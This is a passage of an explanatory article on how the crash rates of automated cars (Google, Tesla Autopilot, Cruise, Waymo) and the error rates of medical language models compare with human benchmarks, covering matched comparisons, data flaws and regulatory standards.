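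At the other extreme, Dixit and colleagues (2016) compared a rate of 21.2 for Google's cars, from a shorter period, with 0.5 for human drivers. The 0.5 came from the California Highway Patrol, whose records cover state and federal highways but not the local streets where most of the testing took place.

| Comparison | Google's fleet, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Fleet's apparent result |
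|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues: all fleet crashes, highway patrol records | 21.2 | 0.5 | 42 times higher |
| Schoettle and Sivak: all crashes (including Delphi and Audi), national police reports | 9.1 | 1.9 | 4.8 times higher |
| The same, with unreported human crashes added | 9.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 times higher |
| Blanco and colleagues: reportable fleet crashes, national police reports | 3.2 | 1.92 | 1.7 times higher |
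| The same, with unreported human crashes added | 3.2 | 4.2 | 24% lower |
| Blanco and colleagues: all crashes on both sides, weighted by age | 8.8 | 20.2 | 56% lower |
| Teoh and Kidd: reportable fleet crashes, Mountain View police reports | 2.19 | 6.06 | 64% lower |

Google's cars did better in comparisons that were more closely matched. The last three rows are the most credible, though each is based on at most 11 fleet crashes.

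Automated cars can still compare poorly with human drivers when the benchmark is well matched. Goodall reviewed 256 California crash reports from all the companies testing there up to March 2020 and found that other drivers ran into the back of self-driving cars 17.2 times per million miles. The human rate in the SHRP 2 study was 3.6. Test cars spend much of their time in busy commercial districts, where human drivers get hit from behind 7.6 times per million miles. Using that benchmark cuts the ratio from 4.8 to 2.3, so where the cars drove explains much of the difference but not all of it. The struck cars were more often stopped than moving, so Goodall suspected that the cause was where they stopped rather than sudden braking.

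Goodall first tried to grade the crashes by severity, as Blanco and colleagues had done, but gave up. A light tap could count as serious if it broke an expensive sensor, and a complaint of neck pain the next day could move a crash with no damage into the most serious category. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided this problem in *Rise of the machines*, the full paper behind the independent IIHS count. They judged whether a reasonable person would report each crash if the car had no costly sensors or company name on its side. In June 2025, NHTSA removed part of the reporting mismatch by raising its reporting threshold for automated vehicles closer to the one police use.

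### Tesla's Autopilot

Mismatched benchmarks have mostly favored Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over.

The first Autopilot death in the United States came in May 2016, when a Tesla drove under a truck in Florida. Tesla defended Autopilot by pointing out that drivers had covered 130 million miles on it before that crash, compared with one death for every 94 million miles nationally (IoT World Today, 2017). One death is too few to establish the 28% lower death rate that these figures imply. The 95% interval for Autopilot runs from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion, and a second death the next day would have halved Tesla's figure to 65 million. The miles also weren't comparable, because the national figure covers every kind of road, while Tesla told drivers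 in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, where crashes are rarer (quoted in NHTSA's 2017 report on the crash).

Differences in road mix alone can make an automated system look much safer than human drivers. In an invented example, both crash once per million freeway miles and four times per million city miles, but the system does 90% of its driving on freeways, while people split theirs evenly between freeways and city roads.

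system: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

humans: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 crashes per million miles

The system looks 48% safer than human drivers even though it is no safer on either kind of road. If it crashed 50% more often than they do on both kinds, its overall crash rate would be 1.95, and it would still look 22% safer.

Tesla's quarterly safety reports, which began in 2018, compared the average distance between crashes with Autopilot on and with Autopilot off but active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, still working. Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids some of the problems of a national average, because the cars are of similar age and design. Autopilot's crash rate was on average 43% lower. But Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed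 limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves.

Tesla didn't publish crash rates by road type, so Goodall had to infer them. In the SHRP 2 recordings, people crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it. He assumed the same ratio for Teslas. In the first quarter of 2021 Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its freeway rate, then:

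0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9

This gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Goodall then applied the road mix of the SHRP 2 drivers, who did 28% of their driving on freeways:

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The same steps barely change the rate without Autopilot, from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Averaged over all 11 quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021, it falls from 43% to 10%, and in two of those quarters Autopilot does slightly worse than the human drivers.

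The remaining 10% is weak evidence in either direction. The freeway shares come from an unpublished study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, many of which drove around Boston, though studies of other makes found that drivers use similar systems on freeways about as much. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which are riskier moments, so even its freeway miles may be easier than average. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on in the five seconds before it, but this only partly corrects for the problem.

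Comparisons between Tesla drivers and the American public need to account for driver age. In a 2018 survey of Tesla owners, only 0.7% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and drivers that young have about twice the average crash rate. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%, with or without Autopilot. In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, Goodall (2024) also lists vehicle age as a mismatch with national data but doesn't quantify its effect. Tesla's cars are newer than most on the road, which probably favors them too.

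The definition of a crash could affect a comparison more than any other factor. Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deploys, which it says corresponds to nearly any crash at about 12 miles per hour or above. Goodall found no human crash rate that clearly matched this definition. SHRP 2 drivers had an age-weighted rate of 668 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles, but only 27 crashes in which an airbag inflated. Autopilot's road-adjusted rate of 38.6 is 94% below the 668 and 43% above the 27. The lower human rate is based on only about nine crashes, so it is a poor benchmark too. Goodall used the broader category to estimate the effect of road type, but he judged a direct comparison with the public impossible.

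In January 2023 Tesla replaced its past figures, saying it had found double-counted crashes, crashes in which no restraint had deployed, and faulty mileage records. It also merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features and one without them. Autopilot's crash rates fell by only 3.6% on average, but the crash rate for driving without Autopilot became much higher. A merged rate should lie between the two original rates, but Goodall found that the new rate was higher than both in eight of 11 quarters.

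In the first quarter of 2020, the new figure did fall between the old ones, but it was so close to the rate without safety features that Teslas would have had to drive 6.3 times as far without those features as with them. Goodall considers that highly unlikely. Tesla's automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive, and in a study of other cars arriving for service, 93% of front crash prevention systems were on. Tesla may classify miles in an unusual way, or some crashes and miles may be missing from the data. Goodall couldn't determine which from the published rates because Tesla doesn't release crash counts or total miles.

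Over the 11 quarters that Goodall had adjusted for road type, the revised figures raise Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 61%. After the same road-type adjustment, the advantage is about 38% instead of 10%. Autopilot had not become any safer in those years. Nearly all of the gain comes from changes to the human benchmark, and outsiders can't check it.

### The 40% drop after Autosteer

NHTSA investigated Autopilot after the Florida crash and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. According to Electrek, the agency's closing report said that Teslas' rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by almost 40%, from 1.3 per million miles, after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted the report's sentence about the drop the same day, and Fortune (2017) took it as support for his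 view that Autopilot prevents accidents and saves lives.

NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the miles. Quality Control Systems, a small research company in Maryland, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, sued when it got no answer, and received the data in November 2018, 641 days after its request. It published its reanalysis in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. The agency had divided 86 crashes by 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed, and 192 crashes by 235.9 million miles afterward. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles.

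The arithmetic was right, but many of the "before" miles were missing. Dividing a car's mileage into before and after requires its odometer reading when Autosteer was installed. Tesla supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it, but for many cars the two were far apart or at least one was missing. The table shows what NHTSA counted for all but about 130 of the 43,781 cars.

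| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one present | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Both absent | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

In the last two groups, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer was installed but no miles. In the second group, it left out every mile between the two readings, about 59 million, or 2.6 times the "before" mileage it did count for those cars. Leaving out miles raises a crash rate, and most of the missing miles affected the "before" rate far more than the "after" rate, so Autosteer appeared to lower the crash rate.

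Only the first group has complete mileage. In that group, the crash rate rose 59% after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Quality Control Systems stressed this result but also doubted it, with good reason. The group includes only 13% of the cars, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.04 to 2.4. Oddly, cars that drove further were less likely to crash in the company's statistical model, so even these records may be faulty. The data also exclude any car wrecked and scrapped before Autosteer came out, which makes the "before" rate too low and exaggerates the rise.

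The most defensible reading is that Autosteer had no clear effect. In *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, an email to a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2019) reworked the figures with estimates for the missing mileage and concluded that Autosteer made "little or no difference" to the rate of airbag crashes (quoted in a reply by Morgan, 2019). A rough check supports this conclusion. If half of the missing 59 million miles in the second group came before installation and half after, the first two groups together had 0.72 crashes per million miles before and 0.75 after. The interval for the ratio of the after rate to the before rate is about 0.8 to 1.4. The even split is a guess, and Quality Control Systems found that the gaps in the mileage data were not random.

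Complete mileage data would not have settled the question either. NHTSA compared all driving before installation with all driving after it, whether or not Autosteer was on. Tesla had also introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so some of the miles before installation were driven without them. The agency could have controlled for such changes by following the same models without Autopilot over the same period, but it asked Tesla only about cars that had it. Insurance data are a partial check. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organization of IIHS, found that enabling Autopilot was associated with 13% fewer collision claims and no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

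By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". When the reanalysis came out the following February, the agency told Insurance Journal (2019) that it was reviewing the report "with interest".

### Mismatches and remedies

| Mismatch | Effect on the automated system | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every scrape counted for the fleet, only police reports for people (Google's fleet) | Looks worse | Count only crashes that both sets of records capture, or remove fleet crashes that a person would not have reported |
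| Crashes counted for people, crashed vehicles for the fleet (Google's fleet) | Looks worse | Count vehicles on both sides |
| National average compared with local streets (Google's fleet) | Looks worse | Use human crashes from the same streets |
| National average compared with mostly freeway driving (Autopilot) | Looks better | Compare rates for each road type, or reweight both sides to the same mix |
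| Too many high-risk ages among the human drivers (SHRP 2), or too few among the system's users (Autopilot) | Looks better | Reweight by age |
| Newer cars compared with the whole national fleet (Autopilot) | Probably looks better | Compare with the same models driven without the system |
| Airbag crashes compared with all reportable crashes (Autopilot) | Looks better | Apply one severity threshold to both sides |
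| Miles missing from the period before installation (Autosteer) | Looks better | Use complete records, and show how the result changes under different assumptions about the rest |
| Comparator redefined after publication (Tesla's revised reports) | Looks better, for reasons outsiders can't check | Publish crash counts, miles and definitions, and keep the old figures available |

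## Which human driver should an automated car have to beat?

A human benchmark matched for streets, vehicles and crash definitions is still an average over everyone who drives there. That average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, and people in old cars without automatic emergency braking. So an automated car can beat the average and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive person on the same trip.

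A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose impaired drivers cover 2% of the miles and cause 30% of the fatal crashes. Everyone else causes the other 70% over 98% of the miles:

unimpaired drivers' rate ÷ average rate = 0.70 ÷ 0.98 = 0.71

A fatal crash rate 20% below the average for human drivers is still 12% above the rate for unimpaired drivers.

Whether such a car would save lives depends on whose driving it replaces. On a representative mix of trips, fatal crashes would fall by 20%. If it replaced only sober drivers, they would rise by 12%. If it replaced only impaired drivers, they would fall by about 95%, because impaired drivers in this example crash at 15 times the average rate. A taxi service that is busiest when bars close would therefore be compared with more dangerous drivers than one that mostly replaces school runs.

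### Ride-hail drivers

Cruise, General Motors' now-defunct robotaxi company, compared its cars with people who drove for ride-hailing services such as Uber, the drivers a robotaxi most directly replaces. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) led the study. Another reason for building a new benchmark, as UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains, was that national records show what kind of road a crash happened on but not how many miles people drove on such roads.

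Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes how researchers recorded 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco from 2016 to 2018, excluding roads with speed limits above 35 miles per hour. The Michigan institute monitored a large fleet, and Virginia Tech monitored a small one with more precise instruments. Some cars belonged to both fleets. The researchers used a statistical model to combine the two datasets into an estimate of 64.9 crashes per million miles.

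Cruise estimated in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than these drivers, which implies a rate of about 23 per million miles for the cars. The table compares this rate with four possible benchmarks for the city, using figures that Chen and Shladover (2024) compared in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*.

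| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Cruise's implied rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate | 64.9 | 65% lower |
| Virginia Tech fleet alone | 50.5 | 55% lower |
| Michigan fleet alone | 36.2 | 37% lower |
| Uber trips, 2020 | 15.5 | 47% higher |

The combined estimate is higher than the rate for either fleet. This can happen because each method missed some crashes, and the shared cars allowed the researchers to estimate how many. In an invented example, one method finds 20 crashes among the shared cars, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both lists. The first method found two thirds of the crashes the second found, so the true total is probably about 30. But if the analysts fail to match two of those 10 crashes across the lists, the overlap falls to 8 and the estimate rises to 37.5.

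Chen and Shladover suspect an error of this kind, arguing that the researchers may have counted some crashes twice because the two records didn't match exactly. They also found it unclear how the researchers decided which crashes had happened inside the study area, and noted that the final estimate used a higher rate than the one the researchers had calculated with high confidence for a small part of the city. Double counting and the higher rate would both make human drivers look worse. Cruise, whose cars were to be judged against the benchmark, had developed the statistical model used to build it.

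However, the Uber figure is probably too low because it depends on drivers telling Uber about their crashes, while Cruise had to report every crash to the federal regulator. The real rate for ride-hail drivers may lie anywhere between the two figures, and Cruise's cars could have been much safer than those drivers or somewhat worse.

Chen and Shladover's own count is even less favorable to Cruise, with 44 crashes in about 727,000 driverless miles in San Francisco, or roughly 61 per million, compared with 14 per million for Waymo. The Cruise rate may be too high, because the company had already announced a million driverless miles, though some of those may have been driven elsewhere. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to support a conclusion about safety.

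Cruise's comparison of more serious crashes is more reliable because the two recording methods gave the same count for human drivers. It covered crashes with an impact of at least about five miles per hour, along with any that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Human drivers had 66 of these, or 11.8 per million miles. Cruise claimed 74% fewer, which implies about three in its first million miles. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from roughly 25% to 95%.

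Even an accurate ride-hail benchmark would be a fairly low bar. Chen and Shladover point out that ride-hail drivers are younger, more often male and on the road for longer hours than the city's drivers as a whole, all of which raise their risk. The benchmark can show whether a robotaxi is safer than the Uber it replaces, but a parent deciding whether to put a child in a robotaxi instead of driving needs a different comparison.

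### Drivers of the newest cars

An average driver's car may be ten or fifteen years old, while a robotaxi is usually new, so part of any safety gap could come from better brakes and warning systems that a human driver could also buy. Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, tested this in a study with Waymo by comparing liability claims, which people make against whoever they think injured them or damaged their property.

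*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes Waymo's results for 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with all human drivers, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, which have modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

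If Waymo's injury-claim rate is 8% of the overall rate and 10% of the rate for new cars, new cars must have about 20% fewer injury claims than cars overall. They have about 14% fewer property-damage claims. Both figures are approximate because of rounding, and they reflect the owners as well as the cars, since people who buy new cars may differ in age and habits. A system that was only 15% better than the average driver might have no advantage over a person in a new car, but Waymo's lead was far too large to be due to newer cars.

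Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police records, because people who want compensation have a reason to report even minor crashes. But a driver who is hit from behind while waiting at a light will rarely face a claim, so a fleet that other people often hit could still have an excellent claims record. Chen and Shladover identified two weaknesses in an earlier version of the study, which covered 3.8 million miles. Swiss Re had to estimate how far its insured drivers drove, and the published comparison merged San Francisco with Phoenix. The newer benchmark doesn't represent a careful driver, because drunk and distracted people also drive new cars.

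### A simulated attentive driver

A careful driver's crash rate is hard to calculate from records of real people. Goodall has proposed using in-car recordings to work out a rate for driving without risky behavior, but drivers who give up one bad habit may take up another. Flannagan and colleagues studied such recordings in 2019 and found that drivers who weren't using a phone were more likely to be distracted by something else.

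Waymo built a simulated driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents someone who never gets tired or looks away, which is true of no real driver. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested Waymo's software against this model in simulations of real fatal crashes.

The crashes came from Chandler, Arizona, which had 107 fatal collisions between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing what the reconstructions were for. Waymo's researchers then simulated the crashes with their software in place of one of the drivers. They excluded crashes on roads where the service didn't run and cases in which another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind. In most of the remaining cases, the Waymo never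 got into danger, because it didn't make the original driver's mistake or had slowed down early. That left 16 cases in which another road user did something unexpected and the Waymo had to brake or swerve hard.

In each of the 16, the researchers reran the simulation with NIEON taking over at the moment of danger. Scanlon and colleagues based NIEON's reaction time on recordings of people who had their eyes on the road, and varied it with how quickly the danger became obvious. NIEON could brake in a straight line or while swerving to either side.

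| Outcome in 16 simulated conflicts | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's software and the attentive driver differed by only two prevented collisions. The injury result is more informative because it also includes crashes that still happened but at a lower speed. With Waymo's software, 7% of the original injury risk remained, compared with 16% for the attentive driver.

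The test covers only the last seconds before a crash. NIEON starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so it benefits from any caution in the software's approach. This makes NIEON harder to beat in those seconds, but the test can't show whether a careful person would have approached more or less cautiously than the software. It also can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because human drivers caused the 16 crashes it uses.

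The standard for an "attentive" driver can also be adjusted. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark for its software and can make it stricter by shortening the reaction time, much like choosing a faster percentile of the human population. Waymo has good technical reasons for making the standard adjustable, but a claim to have beaten an attentive driver means little unless readers know how quickly that driver reacts.

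### The careful driver in law

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the careful driver over the average one. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should meet a standard "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without. The car in the opening example, which beat the average by 20%, could meet the second aim and fail the first. This part of the Act was not yet in force in June 2026, and ministers can't authorize any vehicle under it until Parliament has approved the principles.

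The government's draft, published that month in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), used "equivalent to" and left out "higher than". According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation ran until September 9 and the final principles should go before Parliament in 2027.

The draft describes ten kinds of good behavior, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, which officials can test before a vehicle goes into service. It sets no crash rate that a vehicle must beat. The department rejected a numerical target partly because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one. It also doubted the quality of local police data. If developers use human data as a benchmark, one principle requires the data to come from comparable places and be reasonably representative of unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey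 the traffic rules, which rules out a comparison with the average of all drivers.

UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, compares them with a simulated driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognize that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the force of gravity. At 60 kilometers per hour, the car travels about 19 meters before this driver starts braking. If this driver could have avoided the crash, the automated system must avoid it too. A later amendment added a second model, which brakes gently while the risk is still building. Scanlon and colleagues object to fixed reaction times because people respond at different speeds to different dangers, so a time that is right for one situation may be too lenient or too strict for another.

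A broader UN regulation will cover automated driving in general. UN News (2026) reported its adoption in June. The draft quoted by the Department for Transport requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The UN Secretary-General received the regulation on July 28 as draft Regulation 185, according to a United Nations notice (2026), and the department expected it to take effect in early 2027. Regulators will rely less on fixed tests than they do for lane-keeping. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that they will mainly examine the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and its monitoring of vehicles on the road. Two countries could therefore apply the same wording but have different drivers in mind. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, is considering a definition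 based on someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

Germany's "positive risk balance" is closer to the average-driver standard. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry advised that licensing automated driving is justified only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving. This standard applies to total harm, so avoided crashes can compensate for new ones. Scanlon and colleagues contrast it with "absence of unreasonable risk", which regulators can assess one type of event at a time. A fleet could prevent hundreds of drunk-driving crashes and still fail the second standard if it regularly hit cyclists whom any attentive driver would have seen.

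### Is beating the average enough?

The argument for using the average driver as the standard is that crash deaths involve all kinds of drivers, including drunk ones. An automated system that replaces a representative mix of driving and has fewer crashes saves lives from the first day, and a stricter standard delays that. Some respondents to the British government made this argument against any standard above "careful and competent", and the department agreed that a higher standard would delay the benefits.

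The harm from delaying automated cars depends on how much safer they become in the meantime. Suppose they could take over a tenth of the driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. If they are 20% safer than the drivers they replace, they prevent 800 deaths a year, or 8,000 over ten years. If regulators wait five years for cars that are 40% safer, those cars prevent 1,600 deaths a year for the remaining five years, which is also 8,000. Early approval would save more lives than waiting if the first cars also improved through experience on the road, but fewer if a few shocking crashes turned the public against the technology.

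Critics reply that the average is a poor target. Many of the British respondents considered even the careful and competent driver too low a standard, given what automated cars can do. Industry respondents answered that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. The department also noticed that the behaviors people suggested for a "higher" standard were largely the ones they had suggested for a careful driver. That is a strong practical objection to writing "better than careful" into law, but it doesn't apply to a model like NIEON, which a regulator could make stricter by changing one number.

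Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* questions the comparison with human drivers. Responding to IIHS's finding that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes, it compares cars with public transit, where the death rate is about a tenth of that for drivers. It also lists problems that crash counts leave out, such as robotaxis that block emergency vehicles, pass school buses or drive around empty. Some of these problems can be included in the comparison. For example, if a fleet needed 15% more miles than human drivers to carry the same passengers, 68% fewer crashes per mile would become 63% fewer per trip. Blocked ambulances need a separate measure, and the transit comparison is fair only for journeys that people could make by bus or train.

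The choice between an average and a careful driver probably matters much less for Waymo than for a company whose cars are only slightly better than average. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of the human benchmark, so a careful driver would need a rate less than a fifth of the average to beat it. The choice still matters for deaths, because even Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

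People may not accept a low crash total if the remaining crashes are of a new kind. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had struck her. Most human drivers would probably have realized that somebody was under the car. Defenders of the average can answer that a death counts the same however it happens, and that a company can correct a fault in every car at once, as nobody can with human drivers. But every car in the fleet has the fault until the company finds it. The safety researcher Philip Koopman would judge such cases individually, by asking whether an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have coped. Chen and Shladover, who describe the proposal, found it unclear how anyone would make that assessment in practice.

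A lower average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. In a hypothetical city, crashes kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year before automated cars arrive, and 50 and 30 afterwards. Total deaths fall by 20%, but pedestrian deaths rise by 50%, and those pedestrians may never have chosen to use the new cars. Waymo's results up to January 2025, which the Department for Transport cites, show no sign of such a shift. Injury crashes fell by 92% for pedestrians and by 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The British draft would have automated vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This still allows some increase, and officials have yet to decide how much would be disproportionate.

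## How do language-model errors compare with those of human professionals?

Researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers using the millions of crashes that police and insurers record, but nobody keeps a similar record of bad advice from doctors, lawyers or programmers. To compare language models with these professionals, researchers give both the same cases and grade their answers. Most of these comparisons come from medicine, and recent models match or outperform the doctors in many of them. The size of the gap depends on which doctors took part, what they could look up and how the graders counted mistakes.

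### Severe harm in 100 consultations

ARISE, a research network of clinicians and data scientists at Stanford and Harvard, built a test set called NOHARM to measure how often medical advice from AI could hurt patients. Its 100 cases are based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers changed details that might identify a patient and added ten variants of each case that differ in ways that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history.

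They then listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians independently rated each option from 1 to 9. A low rating means the option could harm the patient, and a high rating means leaving it out could. The researchers counted potential harm as severe only when all three physicians did. A language model checks each written answer against the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

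The version from July 2026 covers 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that search medical references before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. LiSA, a tool from the medical-information company AMBOSS, had the lowest rate, according to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026). More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

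The researchers also scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. LiSA's rate of potential severe harm is 92% lower, and the worst system's is 34% lower. The worst system would put 124 fewer patients at risk of severe harm per 1,000 such consultations than doing nothing would.

Comparing a chatbot with doing nothing is useful for patients who have no other help, but doing nothing is easy to beat on NOHARM's cases. A doctor had already decided that each of these patients needed a specialist's opinion, and the researchers selected cases that mattered clinically. Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom would recover without any advice. Suppose doing nothing would severely harm 1% of them and a chatbot's advice would severely harm 3%. Doing nothing would then be safer, although a chatbot with the same 3% rate on NOHARM's cases would have a severe-harm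 rate about 92% lower than doing nothing.

Counting errors instead of affected patients can also reverse the result. In the 2025 version of NOHARM, the two worst models each made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, compared with 29 for doing nothing. But many of the models' errors fell in the same cases, and every model put fewer patients at risk than doing nothing did. Doing nothing carried severe risk in about 29% of cases in that version and 37% in the later one. The underlying cases were the same, so the increase probably comes from changes in the scoring. Comparisons between systems scored in the same way are therefore more reliable than any single rate. The researchers also warn against reading the rates as frequencies of real events.

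The 1,000 variants add less evidence than their number suggests, because a system that fails one version of a case tends to fail the others too. Statisticians can estimate how many independent cases would carry the same information:

effective number of cases = total answers ÷ (1 + (versions per case − 1) × correlation)

Each case has 11 versions, and the researchers report correlations between 0.5 and 0.85 among answers to versions of the same case, so the 1,100 answers provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. The 2.9% rate therefore has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, which is too wide to rank the best systems with confidence but hardly affects the comparison with 37%.

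### Doctors with and without AI

In April 2026, the NOHARM researchers ran a randomized study of 101 practicing generalist doctors, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and web search but no AI, two with the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between doctors so that practice or fatigue wouldn't favor one condition.

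The doctors did better with AI than with ordinary references, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined answers would have scored higher than either the doctors or the model did. Exchanges averaged 1.8 messages per case, and doctors who sent more messages did no better.

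These scores are not harm rates. They reward a plan for including appropriate actions and penalize it for including inappropriate ones, with mild, moderate and severe potential harm weighted 1, 8 and 24:

precision = weight of appropriate recommendations ÷ weight of all recommendations

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all appropriate actions

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

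Two systems can have the same average score and very different harm rates. In a hypothetical test, every case calls for one vital action with a weight of 24 and eight minor ones with a weight of 1 each. One system always recommends the vital action and omits the minor ones, so its recall is 24 ÷ 32, or 0.75, and its score is 0.86. It never risks severe harm. A second system writes a perfect plan in 76% of cases but omits only the vital action in the other 24%, where it scores 0.40 and puts patients in danger. Its average is also 0.86. LiSA scored 86.15%, and only its separate severe-harm rate of 2.9% shows that it is closer to the first system than to the second.

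The 2025 version included a smaller comparison, in which ten internists answered 30 of the cases without AI. On a safety score that also weights errors by severity, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the doctors (95% interval 7.0 to 12.5), but the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower (16.5 to 21.8).

### Other medical comparisons

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in the journal Nature Medicine, tabulates eight studies that compared physicians with AI. The table below gives the main result from each of seven of these studies.

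| Task | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on six written cases, points earned | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and follow-up decisions on five written cases, points earned | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published case reports | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Correct diagnosis among three suggestions, text chats with patient actors | 76% | not tested | 90% |
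| Appropriate plan for a first visit, patient actors | 72% | not tested | 95% |
| Exact or near diagnosis, 76 emergency patients | 55.3% | not tested | 67.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, 311 simulated emergency cases from hospital records | 78.1% | not tested | 87.8% |

The AI did better than unassisted physicians in every row. Most of these studies used models that developers have since replaced several times. The percentages in the first two rows are shares of the points on a grading sheet, so a score of 43.7% doesn't mean that the AI endangered 56.3% of patients.

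The comment gives no intervals, but they can be estimated for the last two rows. When errors are common, the formula for a ratio needs a correction for the number of cases, n:

interval = ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n))

The percentages in the emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues (2026) correspond to 25 wrong answers for the AI and 34 for the physicians. The ratio is 0.74, with an interval from about 0.49 to 1.10, so chance could explain the difference. Ferber and colleagues (2026) had four times as many cases. Their percentages correspond to 38 errors for the AI and 68 for the physicians, a ratio of 0.56 with an interval from 0.39 to 0.80. Both calculations treat the two sets of answers as independent, but the AI and the physicians judged the same patients, so a paired analysis might be more precise. However, only ten physicians took part in the second study, and another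 ten might have done better or worse.

Brodeur and colleagues used emergency cases from real care, but the cases contained only text, while a doctor at the bedside can also see images and the patient. Ferber and colleagues generated the patients' side of the conversation from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write after diagnosing the patient. According to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), many claims of "physician-level" performance come from narrow tests that don't reproduce the missing information and complicated workflow of everyday care.

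### Which human, under what conditions?

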